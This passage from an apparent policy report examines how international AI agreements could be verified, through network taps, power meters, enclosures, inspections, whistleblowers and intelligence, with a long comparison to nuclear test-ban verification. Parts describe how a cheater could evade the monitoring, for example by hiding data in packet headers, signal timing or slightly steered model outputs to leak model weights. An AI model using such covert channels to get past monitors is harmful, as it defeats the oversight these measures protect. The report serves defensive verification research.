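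The arrangement also has to prevent the tap from being used to spy. A second splitter, on the tap's outgoing fibre, gives the inspected party a copy of everything the tap sends. The inspected party can recompute the fingerprints from its own data and confirm that the tap added nothing. A malicious tap might still hide a message in the timing of its signals, so the inspected party resends them through its own relay on a different schedule. The verifying party uses another splitter to check that the relay did not change the fingerprints, so neither side has to trust a chip that the other made.

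### What gets past a tap

The inspected party might try to smuggle the results of hidden work out through the tapped link by encoding them in the header fields of internet packets, which the sender can fill in more or less freely. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that overwrites these fields with random numbers. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule to remove any message hidden in their timing.

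Hiding a message in the model's answers is much harder to prevent. Because recomputation has to tolerate small rounding differences, a cheat could steer the choice of words slightly without being caught. Cankaya and colleagues put the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In their worst case, 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second and the cheat controls every answer:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

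At that rate, a one-terabyte model would be leaked from the building in under three days. Faking hardware failures to send a signal would leak only about 1,000 bits a day. An edge tap's strength therefore depends mostly on how exactly honest runs can be repeated, which software engineers can work on without any taps.

An edge tap also does not show hidden computation. If a secret workload needed to send out only a short answer, such as whether a weapon design would work, a very small leak would be enough. To detect the workload, the verifying party would need evidence from inside the cluster.

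Copper cabling makes it hard to tap traffic inside a cluster. Nvidia's rack-scale systems join 72 chips with copper cables, and splitters do not work on copper. Either the maker of the network switches would have to redesign its chips to copy out some of the traffic, or a maker of signal repeaters would have to add an extra output. Cankaya expects this to take at least a year before manufacture could begin. Google links more than 9,000 chips in its largest groups, so taps placed only between groups might miss an entire training run.

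Confidential computing could make taps less useful. If chips encrypt their traffic with keys that even the data centre's owner does not hold, the owner cannot give an inspector the original data. Chipmakers are moving in this direction because customers want the security, so a treaty might have to limit the feature.

### Power sensors

A power sensor is much simpler. An electrician fits a meter to the supply of a rack or a building, and it records how much power the equipment draws from moment to moment. Engineers then estimate how much power the declared workload should have taken, based on the computing it needed and how efficiently the chips could have done it. A large mismatch suggests undeclared work.

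The estimate of efficiency is the weak point. Suppose a company declares a training run that took 50 days at 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed. If a good team could have reached 50 per cent, the run would have taken 40 days, and the company could have used the other ten for something else. The meter would show the chips as busy on all 50 days. Baker and colleagues therefore list both workload modelling and the sensors themselves as open problems. The people who best know what efficiency is achievable work at the companies under inspection.

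Power readings reveal little about the model, which should make them easier for an inspected party to accept. At the AViD workshop, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp discussed early work on telling types of workload apart by their power use without leaking secrets. Another commenter on Cankaya's draft would start with coarse signals such as power use, some of which cloud companies already collect. A reading that suggested possible training would then be a reason to send inspectors, even if it proved nothing.

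### Enclosures and guards

A tap doesn't work if the operator can run another cable around it or open the box and change the wiring. A tamper-evident enclosure is a case that shows when someone has opened it. One common design surrounds the electronics with a mesh of fine wires, and breaking a wire erases the device's secret key. TamperSec, one of the companies funded in the 2024 hardware round, is developing cases of this general kind for AI hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite its work as one possible approach but report no tests of it.

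Cankaya does not expect anyone to build an enclosure that is secure against a capable state in the near future, if ever. His design adds cameras, random inspections and possibly guards of mixed backgrounds who watch one another. It also needs sensors for radio signals and sound, because a cheat could use either to send data past the tap. The sensors would transmit only an alarm.

Physical security still requires the consent of the side being inspected. Taps and enclosures reduce what inspectors see, but someone from the other side has to enter the building to install them and return at short notice.

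Monitoring hardware does not need perfect security, because a cheat who wants to remain undetected has to succeed every time. If each attempt to interfere with a tap had a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of discovering at least one of 20 attempts would be 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). However, a state could reduce the chance of discovery per attempt by practising on copies of the equipment at home.

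### Prototypes and trials so far

Teams have published designs, simulations and plans for trials, but very few measurements. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives no results from the firm's pilot or from Lucid Computing's testbed, so readers cannot judge from it how well the equipment resists attack.

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed exists only as a simulation. Their software handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, more than 2,500 times as much. This gap overstates the problem, because they wrote the simulation in Python, a slow language, and in 2020 other researchers built a similar traffic-cleaning device that ran at full speed on a network switch.

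Related equipment is already in commercial use. Germany's stock exchange operator records trading traffic with dozens of taps based on programmable chips, because traders sometimes try to hide what they do from regulators. The German company Infodas sells a network card approved for secret NATO communications. A treaty device would have to combine the speed and reliability of these taps with the security of the card, and satisfy two governments that each suspect the other of tampering with it.

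### What a prototype costs

One AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal prototyping cluster would cost perhaps tens of millions. RAND estimates that a proof-of-concept secure data centre would cost $37 million to $50 million, about nine to twelve times the whole 2024 hardware round.

A first demonstration could be far cheaper. Cankaya and colleagues think one AI server, one gateway and one verification server would be enough, and that a small team could build the gateway in a few months. If that took five engineers six months at $400,000 per engineer-year, labour would cost $1 million. Two servers at $300,000 each would bring the total to $1.6 million, about two-fifths of the 2024 round.

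A cheap test would show whether an edge tap works on ordinary traffic, but not whether taps work on the copper links inside a rack, and it would provide little evidence about a site with thousands of chips. IFP wants AI companies to donate hardware for shared testbeds and then help build a pilot data centre that is verifiable end to end, because parts that work separately may fail when combined.

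### Which shortage limits each step

The design step lacks both skilled people and clear direction on what to build. Cankaya says the field is held back partly by a lack of skilled staff and shared vision, and he asks cybersecurity experts to help with the list of threats, which he calls under-developed. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most. A device that proves a cluster is only answering users' requests differs from one that proves which data went into a training run, so some political demand would help even at this early stage. Doubling the number of experienced security engineers would probably speed up design more than doubling the equipment budget.

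Prototypes need different things depending on where the tap goes. A donor could supply everything needed for an edge tap with $1.6 million, so money is the limit if five suitable engineers are available. Prototyping taps inside a rack requires a system costing millions and also the cooperation of Nvidia or another supplier, which a donor can't buy.

Adversarial testing lacks attackers with the skills of a state. Commercial security firms can find many flaws, and more money would buy more of their time. The most advanced methods belong to intelligence agencies, which have a reason to keep the flaws they find secret. An American agency that found a flaw in a tap might prefer to save it for use against Chinese equipment. The grand challenge that IFP proposes would widen the pool of attackers. Teams would receive small clusters, agree to mock treaties with one another and win prizes for cheating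 undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

The tests must also measure false alarms. One critic of Cankaya's draft pointed out that if accidental faults set off the alarm often enough, the verifying party would get used to ignoring it, and a cheat would not need to avoid detection. Finding the normal rate of faults takes months of honest operation on real workloads, and adding attackers to the tests would not shorten that.

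Manufacturing of monitoring hardware is held back by a lack of buyers. A site needs only about 150 programmable chips at its edge, which existing factories could easily supply. Taps between the AI chips might need many optical switches to jump between fibres at random, and Cankaya thinks the switches could be in short supply. Even the most expensive set of taps in the table would cost about 2 per cent of the $9.3 billion data centre. An owner could afford the taps but has no reason to buy them until a government requires the checks or a rival accepts them too.

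For an edge tap, a plausible schedule is:

| Step | Likely limit | Time | What money cannot shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the design | Security engineers and agreed goals | 3 months | Agreement on what to verify |
| Build a prototype | Money for a small team | 6 months | Little |
| Adversarial testing | State-level attackers | 15 months | The sequence of attack, repair and retest |
| Manufacture and installation | A buyer who consents | 6 to 12 months | The consent itself |

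The testing figure is based on three rounds, each with three months of attacks and two months of repairs. The first three steps take 24 months, slightly longer than Scher and Thiergart allowed for designing and testing a secure processor. The whole schedule takes 30 to 36 months, so a team that started in January 2027 with a buyer waiting would finish between mid-2029 and the end of 2029.

More money could shorten this schedule by funding several designs at once, and by funding honest operation of the hardware, which reveals false alarms, at the same time as the attack tests. Harack and colleagues argue that research now can reduce both the cost of verification and the parties' security concerns, which might make it easier to find a buyer later.

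Data centre builders could make network taps quicker to install later without agreeing to any checks. Cankaya notes that taps are simpler to fit where each type of traffic has its own physical network, and the industry is already moving from multimode fibre to a type that is easier to split. A government that wanted to keep verification possible could ask for both in new buildings before anyone had to decide whether to let inspectors in.

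## What holds back inspections, whistleblower programmes and intelligence

Inspections, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work rely on people rather than new equipment, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of these methods could be ready in under a year. But governments have to permit them and find enough trained people, and inspectors would not be able to see some violations.

### What inspectors would do

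Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech way to keep track of AI chips:

1. Each government lists its data centres that hold AI chips, with the number of chips in each and their owners.
2. Inspectors visit the sites and look for a random sample of the listed chips.
3. They put cameras inside and watch the gates, so that nobody can move chips unnoticed.
4. Owners update the list whenever they sell or move a chip, and the inspectors come back to check.

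In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) also propose that inspectors read the chips' activity logs, examine records of large training runs and look for signs of tampering. They suggest surprise visits too, like those that members of the chemical weapons treaty can demand when they suspect a violation. Baker and colleagues add visits during construction, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a nuclear plant has no hidden rooms.

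Inspectors can find missing chips fairly easily. If a site declares 100,000 chips but has moved 1,000 of them, a random check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Extra chips are harder to find because they are not on the site's list, so inspectors would have to search the building. They would also have to make each sampled chip sign a message with its secret key, since the replica servers in the Super Micro case had genuine-looking labels.

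### Access as a substitute for technology

Scher and Thiergart claim that physical inspection can often replace immature technology, but they assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They describe what governments with that much will could do, and do not predict that governments will have it.

The argument is convincing for simple rules. Inspectors can verify where chips are, or that a data centre is switched off, with little more than cameras and regular visits. They could also enforce a ban on large training runs without seeing any code. During training, large groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas a model answering text requests only has to send out words. A treaty could therefore require data centres to divide their chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and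 a very slow one to everything else. Inspectors would check the cables and leave cameras to watch them.

Based on the traffic figures used earlier for network taps, this limit would make a cheat's training far slower. A group of 128 chips answering text requests would send out about 0.4 gigabits per second. At that speed, sending one full set of updates for a model with 405 billion weights, about 810 GB, would take four and a half hours, while a whole training step in the earlier example took six seconds. A cheat could compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the limit would need a wide safety margin. The limit would also obstruct lawful services that send out images or video.

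Access can also make simple sensors more useful. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting an inspector read the code once while recording the chips' power use. Later, the inspector would only need to check whether the power readings still matched. The owner would have to repeat the process after every major software change, which could mean many visits at a company that updates its models often.

Physical access is much less useful for rules about what a model learns. Servers look the same whether or not the training data include forbidden biology, and their owner can falsify the logs. Inspectors would need to see the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart think a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

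IFP draws a less hopeful conclusion from similar facts. It expects that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would have to rely on large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. It warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it. IFP wants rules that restrict only the most dangerous work, and inspectors alone cannot verify such rules. Governments willing to accept a cap on training or a temporary shutdown would not have to wait for the technology.

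### What a government risks by letting inspectors in

Inspectors could help a rival steal secrets or plan an attack. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* cites a report claiming that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Someone who had toured the building would have a better idea of where to strike.

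IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. Cameras that inspectors bring into a data centre pose a similar risk, so the inspected party would want to examine each one first. Model theft is a smaller worry during a short visit, because the weights fill terabytes and a visitor without electronics could not carry them out.

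Military work makes the problem worse. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) found that at least 88 of the 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres had documented ties to the Chinese military, its defence industry or groups under American sanctions. Strider sells intelligence about China, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. American AI companies also do military work. Scher and Thiergart propose that governments build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, though it is much cheaper to choose a suitable site for a new data centre than to move an existing one.

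Rivals have often refused inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War, as in the 1963 dispute over how many a nuclear test ban should allow each year. It recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the inspections to protect trade secrets.

### How many inspectors it would take

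*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The estimate includes data centres that do no AI work. It probably misses some sites, especially in China, and companies have built more since.

Suppose a team of six visits each site four times a year, and each visit takes every member ten working days, including travel and the report. Each inspector has 160 days a year for this work after training and leave.

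inspectors = sites × 4 visits × 6 people × 10 days ÷ 160 = sites × 1.5

At the $400,000 a year per person assumed earlier, the inspectorate would cost:

| Sites covered | Number of sites | Inspectors | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 largest in the United States and the 50 largest in China | 100 | 150 | $60 million |
| All above 10 MW, low estimate | 335 | 503 | $201 million |
| All above 10 MW, high estimate | 1,325 | 1,988 | $795 million |
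| All above 1 MW, if there are 10,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | $6 billion |

The cost per person is realistic for a government body. The enforcement unit at BIS, the American export-control agency, comes to about $408,000 per post, and IFP's proposed budget for CAISI to about $457,000. A government that wanted inspections could easily afford them for the largest sites, since the low estimate of $201 million a year is about 2 per cent of what xAI's Colossus 1 cost to build.

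The number of visits would be unusual for arms control. New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. In the smallest case in the table, American and Chinese inspectors would each make 200. The earlier START I treaty is a more encouraging precedent, with hundreds of inspections in its first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

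Keeping one inspector on duty day and night requires about seven staff, because a year has 8,760 hours and each inspector works 1,280 of them. Two such posts at each of 100 sites would need almost 1,400 people, compared with 150 for quarterly visits. Cameras and tamper-evident seals, which the IAEA uses on nuclear material, can do some of the inspectors' work if both sides trust them.

The size of the inspectorate depends mostly on how small a site it must visit. The draft superintelligence agreement would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips, which could mean an enormous number of buildings. It would therefore require members to move their chips into a few declared centres, so that inspectors have fewer places to visit. Owners would pay for the move.

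Some sites outside the United States and China might not need foreign inspectors. Weijers, Veld and Baker collected data on 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. Washington could require those companies to report on their own sites, though China would still want some way to check the reports.

Training would take longer than raising the money. If 20 people already know the work and each can train two recruits a year, who then become trainers, the inspectorate would grow from 20 to 60 after one year, 180 after two and 540 after three. If nobody left, it could cover the 100 largest sites within two years and the low estimate of 335 within three. A larger budget would speed this up only if it brought in more experienced people at the start, perhaps data centre engineers or nuclear inspectors.

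Writing the inspection rules could take even longer. The IAEA agreed its model inspection agreement in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. Two governments in a hurry could move much faster than an organisation of many countries, but they would still have to agree which rooms inspectors may enter and what they may write down.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

A whistleblower programme gives employees a safe way to report that their employer or government is breaking the rules. Baker and colleagues propose letting staff confidentially read some of what their employer has declared, since they cannot report a false statement they have never seen. Inspectors would also meet staff regularly in person, so the state couldn't stop reports simply by blocking a phone line. If everyone attends these meetings, going to one does not mark anybody as an informer.

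The meetings would need few people. Two inspectors could talk with each of 1,000 employees for half an hour, twice a year, in 2,000 hours of combined work. That is less than two full-time jobs, not counting travel and interpreters.

Money can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' funds and three whistleblowers received $83 million. An AI treaty might not impose fines, so governments would have to set aside money for rewards. Someone who reports on a powerful state may also need asylum, which is why Scher and Thiergart include guarantees of it.

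The number of people who know about a violation matters a great deal. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others:

| People who know | Example of that size | Chance of at least one report in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A small, carefully chosen team | 18% |
| 85 | Core contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 | 57% |
| 529 | Named contributors to Meta's Llama 3 | Over 99% |

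In practice, the chances that each person will report a secret project are not independent, because a state would choose loyal people and watch them all. AI agents are also taking over more of the engineering, so such a project may need fewer staff each year. But it would also involve people other than researchers. A government that hid a data centre under water would probably have to hire one of the few companies that can build one, and that company's workers would know too.

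Interviews can catch people who do not intend to reveal anything. Employees who agree on a false story will find it hard to keep the details consistent when questioned separately. Scher and Thiergart propose holding the interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety. Baker and colleagues propose limiting the questions to an agreed list to protect other secrets. They note that reliable lie detectors would make interviews more effective but, because governments could abuse the technology, they do not recommend developing it.

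California already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a catastrophic danger, and IFP supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. Domestic protections like these are a start, but an employee who told a rival government about a secret AI project would normally risk prosecution for spying. A treaty programme would therefore need each government to exempt certain reports from its secrecy laws, and most governments would find that hard to accept.

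### Intelligence on hidden data centres

National intelligence is the main way to search for undeclared data centres, and it does not require the other government's consent. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself.

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this clue disappears as the site gets smaller:

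| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | What a satellite can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

The 10 MW limit depends on one study. Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site could put it underground or pump the heat into a lake. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

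Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines. An analyst who noticed a steady 10 MW load would still need a satellite image or an informant to find out what was drawing it.

Agencies can also trace the chips themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million, which is still about 60 times the number used in the training run assumed in earlier chapters. Those chips are probably spread among many owners, but public records would still leave a lot of room for cheating.

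Scher and Thiergart prefer tracing chips to searching for buildings, partly because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, agencies would only have to find the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. Those chips would matter less as newer ones outperformed them.

IFP wants American agencies to collect more intelligence now. It recommends a single organisation for Chinese technology targets, where intelligence officers and analysts would work in the same place and share computer systems. Analysts would have access to all the raw reports from informants and intercepted messages. The agencies would hire AI specialists from private companies, and the president would set the priorities in a classified memorandum. These steps would also help with export controls and economic competition, so an administration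 with no interest in a treaty might still take them.

Intelligence is less useful for persuading others. An agency that finds a hidden data centre may refuse to explain how, because that would expose its source. The accused government can then deny the accusation, and other countries must decide whom to believe. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to catch each other, since each has a strong reason to do so. That would not help if both were cheating, or if one made a false accusation.

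Private groups can publish evidence that anyone can check. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI uses land-use maps, gas turbine permits and images of cooling equipment to estimate the computing power of American sites. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar analysis to companies, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips. It looked only for large, visible sites, so more money would probably raise that share, but finding a site that a state is hiding is much harder.

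### Which limits money can ease

Each of these methods has a different next step:

| Method | Next step | What holds it back | What a donor could fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of declared sites | Permission for a first visit | Consent, then trained inspectors | Trial inspections and training courses |
| Whistleblower programmes | Legal protection and a safe place to report | A decision by governments | Legal advice and secure reporting software |
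| Interviews | Agreement on who may ask what | Consent | Practice interviews with volunteers |
| Intelligence on hidden sites | More specialists working on AI | Government priorities, then recruitment | Public maps of data centres and chip ownership |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend mainly on a political decision, and a government that wanted them could begin within months. Doubling grants to organisations that support whistleblowers would improve that support, but no charity can offer immunity from prosecution or the right to live in another country.

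Inspections need a decision followed by two or three years of recruitment. A government could save much of that time by training inspectors before it has an agreement. They could practise in data centres in their own country, which would require the owners' cooperation but not a rival country's. If no treaty followed, the same people could enforce export controls or domestic safety rules.

Intelligence agencies also need years to recruit staff who understand AI hardware and can pass security checks. Political demand affects them differently because one government can decide to collect more intelligence without other countries' agreement. Private donors usually cannot legally pay for intercepted messages or secret informants.

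Donors could make the biggest difference by paying for a trial inspection, because it would show what a team can learn from a working data centre. A ten-day visit by six people would cost about $150,000 at the rates assumed here. The owner could hide some chips or secretly run a forbidden workload, and the organisers could record how many violations the inspectors found and which company secrets they learned.

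## What held back the verification of nuclear test bans

Nuclear test bans are the best-documented case of rival states trying to agree on limits they would have to verify. The effort took 38 years, from a meeting of scientists in 1958 to a 1996 treaty banning all tests, which has still not taken effect. In a 2026 podcast on AI treaties, the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, argued that past agreements were impossible until people had built the technology to verify them, and that AI is now in a similar position. The history of test bans supports only part of that claim.

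### The experts' plan of 1958

In 1954 a 15-megaton American test exposed Marshall Islanders to high levels of radiation and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. According to Defense Media Network, the bad publicity and the hope of easing tension with Moscow led President Eisenhower to seek a test ban.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out whether they could detect secret tests. This Conference of Experts expected few difficulties and recommended a fairly simple monitoring scheme. Data from American tests that year soon undermined the scheme. Tests in July and August showed that explosions at high altitude were hard to detect, and a series in September revealed problems with detecting underground explosions, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph.

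Talks on a test ban treaty opened on 31 October 1958. *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a paper from the early 1960s, describes the American policy of signing only if an effective control system policed the ban. The Soviet Union initially wanted the ban before the controls, because it thought that inspections without a prior commitment to a ban would help American spies.

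Limited scientific knowledge held back verification in 1958, since nobody could yet reliably tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. But political will was enough for a temporary halt. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing during the talks without any agreed checks, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

### Project Vela

The American government responded to the new data with a large research programme. In December 1958, Eisenhower's science adviser appointed a panel on detecting underground tests, led by Lloyd Berkner. In April 1959, officials gave the research to the Defense Department because leading figures at the Atomic Energy Commission bitterly opposed any restriction on testing. The department assigned it to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now called DARPA, on 2 September, and ARPA issued its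 first work order a month later.

The programme, Project Vela, covered explosions in space, in the atmosphere and underground. About $8 million came from emergency and reallocated funds, and officials later added about $40 million to ARPA's budget request. Spending on seismology alone reached $202 million before 1970, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). If prices have risen about tenfold since then, that is roughly $2 billion today, nearly 500 times the narrow total of $4.1 million for AI verification. The comparison does not mean that AI verification needs as much, because Vela's money also paid for large arrays of instruments and a worldwide network of standard seismographs.

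A lack of money held the research back only briefly, because the president wanted a ban and called the research a high priority. Specialists were also available. A survey that ARPA completed by April 1960 found many capable European researchers willing to take part. Political demand therefore came first, and money followed within a year and attracted people who already studied earthquakes.

The Vela programme began almost four years before the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. For many years its largest part was Vela Uniform, the study of underground tests, which the treaty allowed. The Institute for Progress cites Vela as a precedent for an American programme on AI verification, but describes it as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the treaty. DARPA's own account, *Vela*, also ties the programme to the treaty.

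The correct dates make Vela a better precedent for starting research before an agreement. ARPA began work early enough that the first detection satellites reached orbit in October 1963, the month the treaty took effect. But Vela is a poor example of research producing the agreement its sponsors wanted, because the United States began funding research on underground tests in 1959 and did not sign a ban on them until 1996.

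### Three inspections or seven

*On-site inspection for verification of a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* explains why seismographs were not enough. They can identify most earthquakes as earthquakes, but a few events remain unclear, and a government that finds one suspicious may want to send inspectors.

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, emphasises that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than the results of technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

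Better seismographs could have made up for the disputed difference between three inspections a year and seven. Suppose that seismographs left 20 unclear events in a year, that one was a secret test, and that inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three inspections would have a 15 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. If better seismographs cut the unclear events to eight, three inspections would have a 37.5 per cent chance.

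The governments instead left out underground tests, the part of the ban that needed inspectors. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could watch with its own instruments. The lack of consent to inspections was the immediate obstacle to a full ban, though a better way to identify explosions would have reduced the need for inspections.

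By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor a full test ban to the standard Washington had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the global network that experts proposed between 1958 and 1960. That network would have made monitoring about ten times better than the 1963 standard. Yet governments did not agree on a full ban for almost another 30 years.

### Spending and agreement

Yearly spending also shows little connection with agreements. The figures from 1970 cover ARPA's seismic research and instrument array development, but not the Air Force's running costs.

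| Period | American research money for seismic monitoring | Test-ban treaty signed by Washington and Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 to 1969 | $202 million in all, about $20 million a year | Partial ban, 1963 |
| 1970 | $31 million | None |
| 1974 | $10 million | A limit on the size of underground tests |
| 1979 | $8 million | None |
| 1983 | $18 million | None |
| 1987 | $16 million | None |

The highest yearly budget in the table did not lead to a treaty, and the two governments signed the 1974 limit when funding was a third of that level. Yearly budgets are a crude measure because knowledge from the 1960s was still useful in the 1970s. Even so, if money had been the constraint, the years with more funding should have led to more agreement.

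The military value of testing explains more. Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing for 19 months from 1985, and when it resumed, he offered to stop again if the United States would, but the United States kept testing. By 1988, seismographs outside the Soviet Union could monitor explosions above 10 kilotons, somewhat less than the Hiroshima bomb, with high confidence. Panda and McKeon's judgement that politics was the main obstacle fits this period well.

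There was room for reasonable disagreement about how well smaller explosions could be detected. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued that verification would need extensive instrument networks inside the countries concerned, and that even these could miss some explosions. It concluded that political and military judgements would determine how much risk each nation accepted.

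### Testing the system before the treaty

While governments were making little progress on a ban, scientists worked out how to monitor one. The Group of Scientific Experts began meeting in Geneva in 1976 and included members from both sides of the Cold War. It planned how countries would share seismic records and ran trial exchanges, the last of which began in 1995. Daley notes that the Group spent two decades developing and testing ideas that became part of the treaty's monitoring system.

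American research contributed to the same system. According to the National Research Council, an ARPA-funded computer centre became the prototype of the treaty's International Data Centre, which collects and analyses the records. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban*, a session description from the Seismological Society of America, credits the Vela programme with providing the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations.

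This early work probably saved years. Negotiators began formal talks on a complete ban in January 1994 and had a treaty ready for signature by September 1996, 32 months later. The talks that opened in 1958 lasted almost five years and produced only a partial ban. The end of the Cold War explains some of the difference, but the earlier research also meant that negotiators did not have to invent a monitoring system.

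The research also needed steady funding. In 1990 Congress created a separate fund for university seismology, partly because ARPA had shifted its money towards building systems. The fund issued 57 grants or contracts, but many leading seismologists chose not to apply, largely because its budget was uncertain every year.

### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons. American officials doubted that the Soviet Union was obeying it. Scientists had to estimate the size of a test from the strength of ground movement recorded far away, and the same explosion can produce a stronger or weaker signal depending on the surrounding rock. Better instruments abroad could not fully solve this problem, because scientists needed an accurate measurement at the test site to compare with the distant signal.

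In August and September 1988 the American and Soviet governments held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The first was in Nevada and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. The American team used a cable in a hole near the explosive. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the team worked out the size of the explosion from the wave's speed.

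Lack of access to nuclear test sites held back verification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Only the two countries' leaders could let foreign scientists and equipment in, and neither country needed a scientific breakthrough or a much larger budget. Once the leaders allowed access, progress was quick. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed.

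The experiment is also evidence that working tools can help governments that already want an agreement. Gorbachev wanted limits on testing, and President Reagan had made better verification a condition of ratifying the 1974 treaty. A joint test helped both pursue these aims. The equivalent in AI verification would be for American and Chinese engineers to test the same equipment in a data centre in each country.

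### A ban that works but is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* explains that 44 named countries with nuclear reactors must ratify it before it takes effect. By February 2008, 35 of them had done so. The United States signed in September 1996, but the Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

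The monitoring system is running even though the treaty has not taken effect. According to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, it has identified North Korea's nuclear tests and provides tsunami warnings to 20 countries. A lack of money is not keeping the treaty from taking effect either. The US Energy Department alone had $69.6 million for research on monitoring the ban in the 1997 financial year, though only $0.2 million of that was for on-site inspections.

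Further technical study did not change the outcome. Pierce Corden wrote in 2013 that the American National Academy of Sciences had released reviews of the treaty's technical questions in 2002 and 2012. President George W. Bush's administration never asked the Senate to reconsider the treaty. President Obama's administration said it would, but he left office without another vote.

One technical gap remains, because the ban covers explosions of any size and distant instruments can miss very small ones. De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2025) state in *Developing a machine learning-based verification method for subcritical nuclear tests* that nobody can yet verify compliance with this zero-yield rule, and they are developing a method that uses gamma-ray measurements.

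The inability to detect the smallest tests still matters politically. In October 2025 President Trump justified a statement on American nuclear testing by pointing to other countries' testing programmes. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, an advocacy paper by a former Pentagon official, defends him. Detecting every militarily important test would not end this argument, because one side could still object to tests too small to detect.

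### Where the comparison with AI fails

Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, so governments could monitor most tests without entering the other country. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what it is running. The partial treaty of 1963 therefore has no close equivalent in AI, except perhaps an agreement that covers only very large data centres.

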